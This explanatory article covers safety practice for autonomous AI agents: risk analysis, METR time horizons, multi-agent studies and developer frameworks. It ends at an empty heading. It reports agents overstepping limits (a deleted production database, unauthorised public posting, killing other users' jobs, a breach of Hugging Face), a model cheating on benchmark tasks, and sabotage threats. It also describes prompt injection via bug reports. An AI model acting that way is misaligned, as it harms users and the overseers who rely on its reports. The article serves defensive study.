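# How developers manage the safety of autonomous AI agents before and after launch

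## Why does an AI agent need a different safety plan from a chatbot?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and left to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent runs code, browses websites, sends messages and changes files by itself, sometimes for days. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build both, often on the same underlying model. Their safety plans for agents include analysing what could go wrong, testing before release, limiting what the agent may do and monitoring it afterwards, most of which would make little sense for a system that only writes text.

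### One agent and its parts

Suppose an online shop gives its engineers a coding agent. One engineer asks it to find out why some invoices show the wrong sales tax and to fix the problem.

A tool is anything outside the model that it can operate. Here the tools are a command line, the shop's code files, and a database of customers and orders. The model picks a tool and specifies how to use it, the surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the model picks again. To count as an agent under the definition in *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 35 developers of such products at IBM, a system also needs autonomy. This means it decides for itself which actions to perform and carries out several in a row.

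A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the model's reasoning, its actions and their results. Much of the safety work on agents consists of reading trajectories, either with software or by eye. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many failures show up only in the trajectory. An agent can go wrong silently and return a plausible result, whereas an ordinary program often stops with an error message where it breaks.

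The shop would probably run its agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. The sandbox might contain a copy of the code and have no internet access. But the tax bug only appears in real orders, so somebody connects the sandbox to the database. Each connection like this makes the agent more useful but weakens the sandbox.

The files the agent reads include bug reports, which outsiders can submit. A report might contain a hidden line telling the agent to copy customer records into its reply. That line is a prompt injection, an instruction placed in material the agent reads and meant to make it serve someone other than its user. The attack is possible because the model receives both the engineer's request and the outsider's bug report as text and has to work out which to obey.

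### What changes when output becomes action

A person can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent's bad action has already happened by the time anyone reads about it. Some actions are easy to undo, such as a change to code when old versions are kept. But a sent email can't be unsent, and a deleted database table is lost unless someone made a backup. Publication is also hard to reverse. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that posted a result on a public site although its instructions were to share it only internally. Staff closed the post quickly, but other people had already seen the method and used it.

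Errors also build on one another. Huo and colleagues describe an agent that misreads its instructions at the first step, then works competently on the wrong task until it gets stuck in an endless loop. They note that agents often take more than 40 steps when resolving an issue in a software project. Of the 35 IBM developers, 19 raised inaccuracy as a risk and described how mistakes compound over a long run.

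The arithmetic is simple. Say the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If failures are independent and nobody repairs any of them, the chance of a run without a single failed step is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for every step:

- 40 steps: 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%
- 100 steps: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If an agent is right 99% of the time at each step, and its errors are independent, a run of 69 or more steps is more likely than not to contain a mistake. To complete 100 steps without a mistake nine times in ten, the agent would need to be right about 99.9% of the time at each step.

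The 37% figure depends heavily on both conditions in that calculation. Agents do repair mistakes. A coding agent, for example, runs the tests, sees one fail and tries again. If it fixes half of its errors before they matter, the 37% rises to about 61%. But reliability may not stay at 99%. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and had to train them specifically to do better. The true figure for a given agent could therefore be above or below 37%, and a failed step does not necessarily cause harm. Still, the calculation explains why a model that seems nearly flawless in conversation can be unreliable at long jobs.

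Hostile text can also do more harm through an agent than through a chatbot, which can only write something in response. The shop's agent has a key to the customer database while it reads a stranger's bug report. Ten of the 35 developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed mentioned risks to the resources their agents connect to, including misuse of outside tools and damage to connected systems.

An agent can also cause harm through a series of steps that are each allowed. The shop's agent may be allowed to read the orders table, save its working notes to a file, and put files in a folder shared with the whole company. If it does all three in a row, it can expose customers' home addresses to every employee. A control that checks one action at a time can approve every step. OpenAI saw this problem during limited internal use of a long-running model, and concluded that a monitor must also assess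 "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" This is much harder to automate than checking a command against a forbidden list, because the answer depends on what the user wanted.

### How long a task can an agent handle?

The best-known measure of how well agents handle longer tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR proposed the "50% time horizon", which is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human.

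METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR times paid, skilled professionals on most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1) that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Using 80% instead gives a stricter, shorter horizon.

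The name misleads people because a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long the agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, and how long they run in practice is a separate matter. The 50% success rate is also an average, and an agent may do much better or worse on a particular two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company whose work resembles the failing third would see a success rate much lower than 50%.

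By May 2026, time horizons had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that month, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary account, this is because only 5 of the 228 tasks take a human that long. At 80% reliability, the same model's horizon was about four hours, according to technology writer Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

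OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then made the measure unreliable in another way, by cheating on some tasks. According to Metavert, METR's June 2026 report put the model's 50% horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of the three robust. In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

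The scale is uneven even within its range. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks are barely more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

Estimates based on real work are lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. His OpenAI figure includes his own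 adjustments, and neither figure is directly comparable with METR's, because the professionals METR timed lacked the background that a company's own staff have. He estimates that this accounts for up to a tenfold difference, which would still leave a gap.

The horizon is a rough guide to how large a job people will soon give an agent, but a poor guide to how long the agent can safely run unwatched, because METR scores whether the task got done, not how much damage a failure does. A failed attempt at the tax bug could mean anything from an unchanged program to a thousand wrongly edited invoices.

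### Three sources of harm

Suppose the shop discovers that its agent has copied customer records somewhere they should not be. This could have happened in three quite different ways.

An employee may have misused the agent by asking it to do something harmful, in which case the agent worked as designed. Chatbot developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, but misuse of an agent is more dangerous because the agent can carry out a plan as well as describe it.

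An outsider may also have hijacked the agent, for example through a prompt injection in a bug report. In that case the engineer is a victim, and judging the engineer's request wouldn't reveal the attack because the request was innocent. The useful safeguards either help the model ignore instructions from strangers or limit what it can reach when it fails to.

An agent can also cause harm when nobody meant any. It may make an error, or it may take an unauthorised action (one that its user or developer did not permit) because the action seemed to help with the task. At IBM, the cybersecurity team noticed one product's agent "trying to find and delete root folder", the top-level folder that holds everything else. Lee and colleagues report that eight developers worried that agents would break the rules set for them.

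The result in the database may look the same in all three cases. Developers can usually tell them apart from the agent's trajectory, which is a good reason to keep it. Limiting the agent's access helps in all three cases, because an agent that cannot open the customer table cannot leak it, regardless of who or what prompted the attempt.

### Who controls what

The model developer trains the model and decides what it refuses, how it treats instructions found in documents, which tests it must pass, and whether to withdraw it. The developer generally does not know what a particular shop keeps in its database.

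The company that builds a product on the model chooses the tools, writes the standing instructions, sets up the sandbox, and decides which actions need a person's approval. The IBM developers, who did this kind of work, typically wrote their rules for the agent into its prompt. One complained that such rules can be violated, so "the constraints are not really constraints". A read-only database account, by contrast, blocks writes even when the model doesn't follow its prompt.

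The user picks the task, grants access, answers requests for approval and can stop the run. The shop's engineer knows best what the fix should look like, but can't change the model and usually can't change the product either. Some companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are both developer and product company because they sell coding agents built on their own models.

This division goes back at least to *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI. They called the middle party the "system deployer". They treated being an agent as a matter of degree: a system is more of an agent when its goal and environment are more complex, when it adapts better, and when it acts with less supervision. They proposed seven practices: checking that the agent suits the task, restricting its actions and requiring approval for the most consequential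 ones, giving it cautious defaults, making its activity understandable to the user, monitoring it automatically, making each agent traceable to somebody accountable, and keeping the ability to shut it down. They presented these as a starting point and listed open questions about each.

### The stages of a launch

Developers bring an agent into use by degrees, and their options narrow as more people depend on it.

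| Stage | Who uses the model | What the developer can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Testers and automated exercises | Retrain the model or abandon it |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff, for real work | Pause access inside the company |
| Limited release | Selected customers or outside testers | Withdraw access from a known group |
| General release | Any customer, including product companies | Tighten limits, block accounts, return to an older model |
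| Update | Existing customers, with a changed model, tool or limit | Restore the previous version |

The order can vary. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal deployment of its long-running model, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited internal access. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, gives up most of the later options because it cannot recall downloaded copies.

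An update can add risks that are easy to underrate because the model itself may stay the same. If the supplier of the shop's coding agent adds an email tool, the agent can now send customer records to someone, when before it could only read them. Earlier tests did not cover that.

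## How do developers work out what could go wrong?

Developers borrow most of the method from fields such as medical devices and nuclear power, where engineers look for hazards before anyone uses a product. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, following the order in the general standard ISO 31000. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, a definition taken from the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51.

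### The steps of a risk analysis

For an agent like the online shop's, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Describe the agent and its permissions. The team writes down what the agent is for, who uses it, which tools it can operate and what each tool's account allows. "It has database access" is too vague, because an account that only reads orders is far less dangerous than one that can delete the whole table.
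2. List the hazards, including uses nobody intended. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically.
3. Trace each hazard from cause to consequence. "Data loss" is only a heading until someone writes down how the agent would come to delete the data and what the shop would lose.
4. Estimate how likely and how severe each outcome is.
5. Assign controls, and make somebody responsible for each one.
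6. State what risk remains with the controls in place, so that whoever approves the launch knows what they are accepting.

Teams usually repeat this analysis, because a new control changes the system they described at the start. A backup program, for example, adds its own account and permissions to the system.

Likelihood is the hardest thing to estimate because the worst events are rare. Suppose a team runs its agent on 10,000 test tasks and never sees a destructive command. The true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, because an agent with that rate would complete 10,000 tasks without a destructive command about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 runs without a destructive command, on tasks that resemble the real ones.

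Developers rarely publish the results of their internal safety work. The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, found that developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of them. Only four had an agent-specific system card, the document a developer publishes to report tests, risks and safeguards.

### A bow-tie for a deleted database

A bow-tie diagram has one unwanted event in the middle. Its causes are on the left, each with preventive controls that should stop it from leading to the event. The consequences are on the right, with protective controls that should limit the damage. Lee and colleagues had IBM developers draw one for a risk they had worked on. The right-hand side is useful because it makes people plan for what happens if prevention fails, which they can skip when they only list hazards.

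Take a coding agent that deletes production data, meaning the live data a business runs on. This has happened: in July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a user's production database. The left side of the shop's diagram might look like this:

| Cause | Preventive control |
|---|---|
| The agent mistakes the live database for a test copy | Keep the live database's password out of the sandbox |
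| The agent meets an error and tries to fix it by wiping and rebuilding the database | Require a person's approval for destructive commands |
| A prompt injection in a bug report tells the agent to delete records | Give the agent an account that cannot delete |
| An employee asks for a clean-up without realising how much it covers | Show what the command would delete before it runs |

And the right side:

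| Consequence | Protective control |
|---|---|
| Orders and customer records disappear | Backups |
| The shop cannot take new orders | A standby copy of the database |
| Nobody notices for weeks, and damaged backups replace good ones | An alert when a table suddenly shrinks |

The next step is to put numbers on a path through the diagram. Say the company that supplies the agent has many customers, who together give it 10,000 tasks a day. The agent issues a destructive command in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, the approval step misses 10% of those commands, and backups fail 5% of the time. These inputs are invented, but the calculation is the one a real team would do:

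10,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 unrecoverable losses a day

That is one loss about every 200 days on average, so the chance of at least one loss within a year is about 84%.

If users get into the habit of approving everything, the 0.10 becomes 1 and the company should expect a loss every 20 days, even if the model and backups stay the same. The calculation also helps the company compare fixes. Halving the rate of destructive commands or halving the failure rate of backups would each increase the expected time between losses from 200 days to 400, so the company can choose whichever is cheaper.

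Multiplying 0.10 by 0.05 assumes that the two barriers fail independently, meaning that backups are no more likely to fail when the approval step has failed than at any other time. This is the weak assumption. In the worst case, backups fail only when approval has also failed. Both barriers then fail together on 5% of destructive commands instead of 0.5%, and the company loses data every 20 days. Measuring each barrier separately would not reveal the problem, because the failure rates would still be 10% and 5%.

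Different barriers often fail for the same reason. The password that lets an agent delete a database may also give it access to the backups. If someone has labelled the live database "test", both the agent and the person approving its command may mistake it for a test database. A second AI model that screens commands may make the same mistake as the first. Of the 35 developers Lee and colleagues interviewed, 17 worried that controls were themselves inconsistent, since many were built on AI. A team should therefore ask what single fault would defeat both barriers in each pair, and keep the backups under an account the agent can't access.

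### What the published hazard lists cover

Developers can start from the lists of agent hazards that several organisations publish. The lists group hazards so differently that an accidental deletion falls under a different category in each.

The list from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, is mostly about how attackers get at an agent. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce its ten entries:

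- hijacked goals
- misused tools
- abused identities and privileges
- compromised outside components
- unexpected code execution
- poisoned memory
- insecure messages between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

Six of the ten risks on the list come with a named incident, which makes the list unusually concrete. The example for rogue agents is Replit's case. But an agent that misunderstands an instruction like "clean up the orders table" is neither rogue nor under attack. A team could file that mistake under misused tools, but it would have to think of the mistake first, and most of the entries are about other kinds of problem. The list has no entry for unfair treatment of customers.

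IBM's list sorts risks by where they originate. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) began with four categories: input, inference (the model at work), output and non-technical risks. The atlas now has a category for agents too. One of its entries, IBM's *Function calling hallucination risk for AI* (2025), covers an agent that calls the wrong tool or gives the right tool the wrong settings, which describes the accidental deletion well. The atlas is weaker on long runs, and Lee and colleagues found that it did not fully capture three of the risks their developers raised: agents breaking their rules, compounding errors and compounding delays. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which presents a rival list, adds that IBM's arrangement suits development work but is awkward for legal compliance, because regulators sort risks by type of harm.

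UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile in February 2026. It sorts risks by type of harm. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), a trade-press account, the profile has seven categories, including discrimination, privacy and security, misinformation, misuse and loss of control. It also grades agents from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. This is the broadest of the three lists and covers hazards that a security team might never consider, such as one agent's false statement spreading because other agents reuse it. The deleted database could count as a security failure or as a loss of control, depending on why it happened. The profile's weak point is measurement, as it describes many of the techniques for measuring these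 risks as underdeveloped.

It helps to use a list of attacks alongside a list of harms, because each omits different risks. None of the lists can show how likely an attack or harm is for a particular product, because that depends on the product's permissions and users.

### When nobody can list what the agent will do

The first two steps of the analysis assume that someone can say what the system is for. Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose systems and address narrow ones. A model that scores card payments for fraud has only one activity to list. The shop's agent's activities are harder to list, because it may fix a tax bug on Monday and reorganise the product catalogue on Tuesday, and next month someone may connect it to the email system.

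Developers also can't list every sequence of actions. An agent with 20 tools that takes 40 steps can use them in 20⁴⁰ sequences, or about 10⁵². Most would be pointless or harmless, but no team could check them all to find the harmful ones.

One solution is to start from what the agent could damage instead of what it might do. The shop has a short list of things it must not lose. For each, the team can ask whether the agent can reach it and whether the shop could get it back, without predicting why the agent would touch it. Official advice takes a similar approach. On 1 May 2026, according to Shadow AI Watch (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from five countries published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. As quoted by VERIK (2026), it tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. VERIK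 objects that the guidance names what to control but doesn't explain how to control it, or how a company would later prove that its controls had worked.

This approach works best for damage that somebody can reverse, since a backup is no help once customers' addresses have leaked.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) proposes comparing each action with approved limits before the action runs, using a catalogue of 48 controls that the article itself promotes. It criticises the Berkeley profile for assuming that a company can fix an agent's scope beforehand, and argues that checkpoints triggered by, say, a number of tool calls come too late, because the agent may already have made the decisions that matter. It also points out that stopping an agent does not stop other agents it has handed work to.

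The criticism is partly unfair, since the profile, as PPC Land describes it, includes human approval before an agent communicates with outsiders and checks on plans before the agent carries them out. Somebody still has to write the approved limits in advance, but the proposal replaces a list of everything the agent might do with a much shorter list of what it is allowed to do. However, checking actions one at a time can let through a harmful series of permitted actions, as in the earlier example of the shop's notes file.

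*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for risk assessments that cover whole trajectories and how an agent reaches its results, because looking at outputs is not enough. The Berkeley profile notes that two abilities that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. A team can look for dangerous pairs, such as reading private data and sending messages, long before it could list every task that might combine them.

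### Why groups of agents need an analysis of their own

So far the analysis has dealt with one agent. Companies increasingly give large jobs to teams of agents, and a team may not behave well even if every agent in it is a copy of a model that behaves well alone.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five Claude models. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients, it had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The task therefore tested which goal the agents would give up.

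Srinivasan and colleagues gave the job either to one agent or to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model, and repeated each set-up about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

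Stronger models don't always make worse teams. In a second task, a news recommender that had to trade readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models lost between 12 and 17. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of the single agent or from the same team's results on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the teams' worse results mainly to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, single agents beat teams by 24 points on the sepsis task. The difference shrank to 4 points when the analysis controlled for those three behaviours, which accounted for 84% of it.

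That figure needs some caution because it is a statistical association and because the AI model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, although its instructions required a quotation as evidence for each label. The same behaviours explained the gap much less clearly on the recommender task. The researchers got stronger evidence by assigning the responsibility to someone.

The researchers made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and had the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. Together, these measures raised the sepsis score by 32 points over the ordinary team, to slightly above the single agent's. They were also the most reliable remedy on the recommender, though teams of Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short. Neither a group chat nor having agents review one another's work reliably helped, even when the reviewers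 were instructed to look for safety problems. In a bow-tie analysis, eight reviewers running the same model would not count as eight independent barriers. All the teams used Claude models, so other developers' models may behave differently.

Agents that work for different people have further problems because they don't share a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource. Either one agent, the coordinator, served everyone, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could usually message one another. The researchers ran most scenarios 20 times in each arrangement, on up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The results below are for Claude Opus 5, except in the last row, which covers all the models tested. Each percentage is a share of the best achievable outcome.

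| Shared resource | One coordinator | Separate agents that can talk | What helped separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | An extra agent that directs the others |
| Queue for releasing code | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | Stricter booking instructions |
| Group orders and bookings | About twice the rate of separate agents | About half the coordinator's rate | Blocking checkout until the agent has read its messages |

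Part of the gap arose because separate agents had to pass facts to one another, while the coordinator received every request directly. In group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the crucial request, but it had the message in view only 47–67% of the time when it ordered. When a rule blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were simply run again.

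Information doesn't explain all of the results, though. In the computing scenarios, a smaller share of agents took part when groups were larger. Among agents running Claude Sonnet 5, 66% acted at least once in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message each other directly, scoring 81% compared with 70% when they could, in the runs that allow a comparison.

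A group's total score can also hide harm to one user. Agents running OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank another user's computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times a run, whereas agents running Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Developers who looked only at the total would count this interference as success, so they need to assess the harm to each person separately. The consent figures come from an AI judge that Paliskara and colleagues did not check against human judgments.

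The remedies did not transfer between settings. Putting one agent in charge helped with the computing budget, but giving one agent sole control of checkout did almost nothing for group orders. The hazard list for a team of agents therefore also needs to cover who is responsible for the combined result, which messages must arrive before an irreversible action, and whether one agent can cancel another's work.

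The answers also depend on who owns the agents. A company that runs all nine can appoint a safety lead, but Paliskara and colleagues warn that nobody can assume a lead exists in a shared workspace. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three arrangements: agents under one organisation, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. From the first arrangement to the third, the deploying company can apply fewer of the controls itself. If the shop's agent starts placing orders with a supplier's agent, the shop can still list what might go wrong between them, but some of the controls will belong to the supplier.

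## How do they decide which risks come first?

A hazard analysis usually finds more risks than a team can address before launch, so the team has to rank them. The laboratories that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish frameworks that start from the worst harm a model could cause. Teams that build products on those models tend to start from whatever would make the product fail. For example, a product team would give high priority to the risk that an agent deletes an online shop's orders, but a laboratory's framework for catastrophic risk would not cover it.

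### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Since April 2025, OpenAI has given the most attention to "tracked categories", abilities that create a risk meeting five criteria. The table applies these criteria to an agent that automates cyberattacks and to one that carries out a long harmful plan without human direction, an ability OpenAI calls long-range autonomy.

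| Criterion | What it means | Automated cyberattacks | Long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace how frontier AI would lead to the severe harm | Yes: the agent finds and exploits weaknesses in many systems | Only in outline: the harm depends on what else the agent can do |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for harm | Yes: testers can set it hacking tasks | Not rigorously yet |
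| Severe | The harm could reach OpenAI's definition | Yes, if attacks hit critical systems | Yes, if the plan is a major cyberattack |
| Net new | Nobody could do the same without frontier AI, at that scale or cost, with tools from about 2021 | Yes: attackers would need far fewer skilled people | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can repair it | Yes: critical services could stop at once | Depends on the plan |

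The individual answers are reconstructed from the framework's text, but the results are OpenAI's own. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity, biological and chemical abilities, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. It made long-range autonomy a "research category" because the threat model (the account of how the harm would come about) was not mature enough. The other research categories are deliberate underperformance in tests, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats.

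For a tracked category, OpenAI maintains a threat model, tests each covered release for the ability, and must have safeguards in place once a model reaches a set level. For a research category, it commits to develop the threat model, work on better tests, and share summaries of findings where feasible. An agent could therefore become much better at carrying out long plans unsupervised without reaching any level at which the framework holds back its release.

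Autonomy matters more once an agent is also highly capable in a category OpenAI tracks. OpenAI plans to respond to long-range autonomy by requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, if the model reaches either of the framework's two capability levels, High or Critical, in a tracked category. The framework's reason for linking the two is that a model with both hacking skill and autonomy might get past sandboxes and monitoring, and OpenAI would then struggle to control every other risk as well.

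Measurability is the most questionable of the five criteria. The framework uses it to decide which risks get the strictest treatment, but being hard to measure doesn't make a risk smaller. The criterion does make sense as a test of whether a threshold is possible, since OpenAI can't set a threshold for an ability it can't measure.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in the April 2025 update. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles that risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety experts were divided over the update as a whole.

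### Did the 2026 rewrite change the criteria?

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises an approach broader than the current framework but gives no new criteria for choosing risks.

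OpenAI's old criteria still appear to be in force. In late September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The contents of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) list the same three tracked categories as in 2025. The card's risk assessment also still uses the High and Critical levels, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the newsletter writer thezvi.

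The amount of evidence OpenAI must present before a model can move to its next stage has changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It also describes a safety review before each new stage, as a model moves from research to staff use to release.

If OpenAI revises its categories, long-range autonomy is an obvious candidate for higher priority. Axios describes growing evidence that leading laboratories' models can plan and carry out attacks in pursuit of broader goals, especially with safeguards lowered. This behavior is close to OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy.

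### How Anthropic chooses its catastrophic risks

Anthropic covers its most serious risks in Risk Reports, which it expects to publish every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the current version of its safety policy, came out in February and covers four risks:

- sabotage by AI models that work inside powerful organisations
- automated research that rapidly speeds up progress in technical fields
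- help for individuals or small groups in making known chemical or biological weapons
- help for better-resourced groups in making new ones

Anthropic prioritizes threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood. AI must also play a clear role beyond that of other technologies. An attack that has been rare or not very damaging in the past gets lower priority unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. Anthropic also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether the threat would give little warning, which makes prevention more important.

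The first test uses expected damage, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, summed over all harms. Anthropic sometimes roughly estimates this and at other times reasons informally.

Anthropic includes sabotage by AI agents because it could make a later catastrophe more likely, even though the direct damage might be small. An agent that writes much of a laboratory's code could plant a security weakness or alter the results of safety research, either in pursuit of a dangerous goal or by mistake. If sabotage raised the chance of a global catastrophe from 2% to 3%, the increase would be half the original risk, so the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe itself. Anthropic gives a 50% increase as its example of an effect large enough to prioritise. It also expects that working on sabotage now will give it early experience of problems it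 will face with other risks.

Developers can prioritize a risk even if they think it is unlikely. Anthropic rated three of the four risks "very low", adding "but not negligible" for two of them, and the fourth, new chemical and biological weapons, low with substantial uncertainty.

Anthropic and OpenAI both start from severity but reach different lists. Anthropic's list includes sabotage, and the closest match on OpenAI's is undermining safeguards, which OpenAI only researches. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't require a risk to be measurable, and it covers new weapons even though it calls that threat model "inherently uncertain". Anthropic's preference for threats that give little warning can conflict with OpenAI's measurability criterion, since a danger that is hard to measure may also be hard to see coming. OpenAI tracks cyberattacks, which are not one of Anthropic's four risks, though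 a separate Anthropic team monitors how people use its models in them.

Anthropic's approach seems better for deciding what to worry about, and OpenAI's seems better for deciding where a firm threshold is possible. Both still require judgement, because developers using either one have to guess how likely an unprecedented disaster is.

### What IBM's product teams put first

The best evidence on product teams comes from Lee and colleagues' interviews with 35 IBM developers, who most often worked on products for customer support, information technology and corporate services.

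Before the interview, each developer picked the three principles that most concerned them about their product from a list of eight that included fairness, accountability and privacy. They also rated how relevant various agent risks were to the product. The researchers then randomly drew five of the risks the developer had rated relevant. In an interview of about an hour, they asked the developer to rank these risks and explain the order.

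| Concern | Developers who raised it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Model inaccuracy | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of company secrets or personal data | 14 |
| Attacks on resources, or damage to them | 10 |
| Agents violating their policies | 8 |
| Results that are hard to reproduce | 8 |
| Unclear responsibility for an agent's actions | 8 |
| Compounding errors | 7 |
| Compounding delays | 4 |
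| Unauthorised use of the agent | 3 |

The counts measure how many developers raised each concern, not how highly they ranked it. Reproducibility was a concern because an agent may pick different tools and plans for similar requests, which makes a fault hard to recreate. One developer said that if the team couldn't reproduce an output, "it's really hard to fix whatever comes out."

Developers mostly explained their rankings by talking about consequences for the product. They ranked a risk higher if it could reduce the quality of the agent's work (14 developers), make users less willing to adopt it (13), cause failures in live use (12), violate regulations (11) or undermine the aims of the business and its clients (9). One developer, whose agent answered credit card questions, said a made-up answer could not be "just a silly mistake" because it could cost users heavily.

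Developers ranked a risk lower when they were confident in the system. Fourteen considered how robust they thought the model, tools and architecture were, and 13 looked at existing data protection and data flows. One ranked incorrect tool calls lower because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models." Another put off addressing the risk that an agent would exploit users' trust because it came much later on the product's road map.

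Developers also tended to rank risks with no well-understood fix above those that looked easy to fix. One developer prioritized leaks of proprietary data partly because nobody yet fully understood how to prevent them. OpenAI does almost the reverse, putting poorly understood risks on the research list.

Ranking a risk highly did not guarantee that the team would mitigate it. Of the 35 developers, 22 said mitigation added engineering costs, and 15 described having limited ownership of risks in parts that other teams had built or that seemed outside their job. Ten said mitigation competed with business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure. One developer's agent depended on another team's tool, which had a security weakness. The other team didn't consider the weakness a priority, so the developer's team had to look for workarounds.

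### Making the product less agentic

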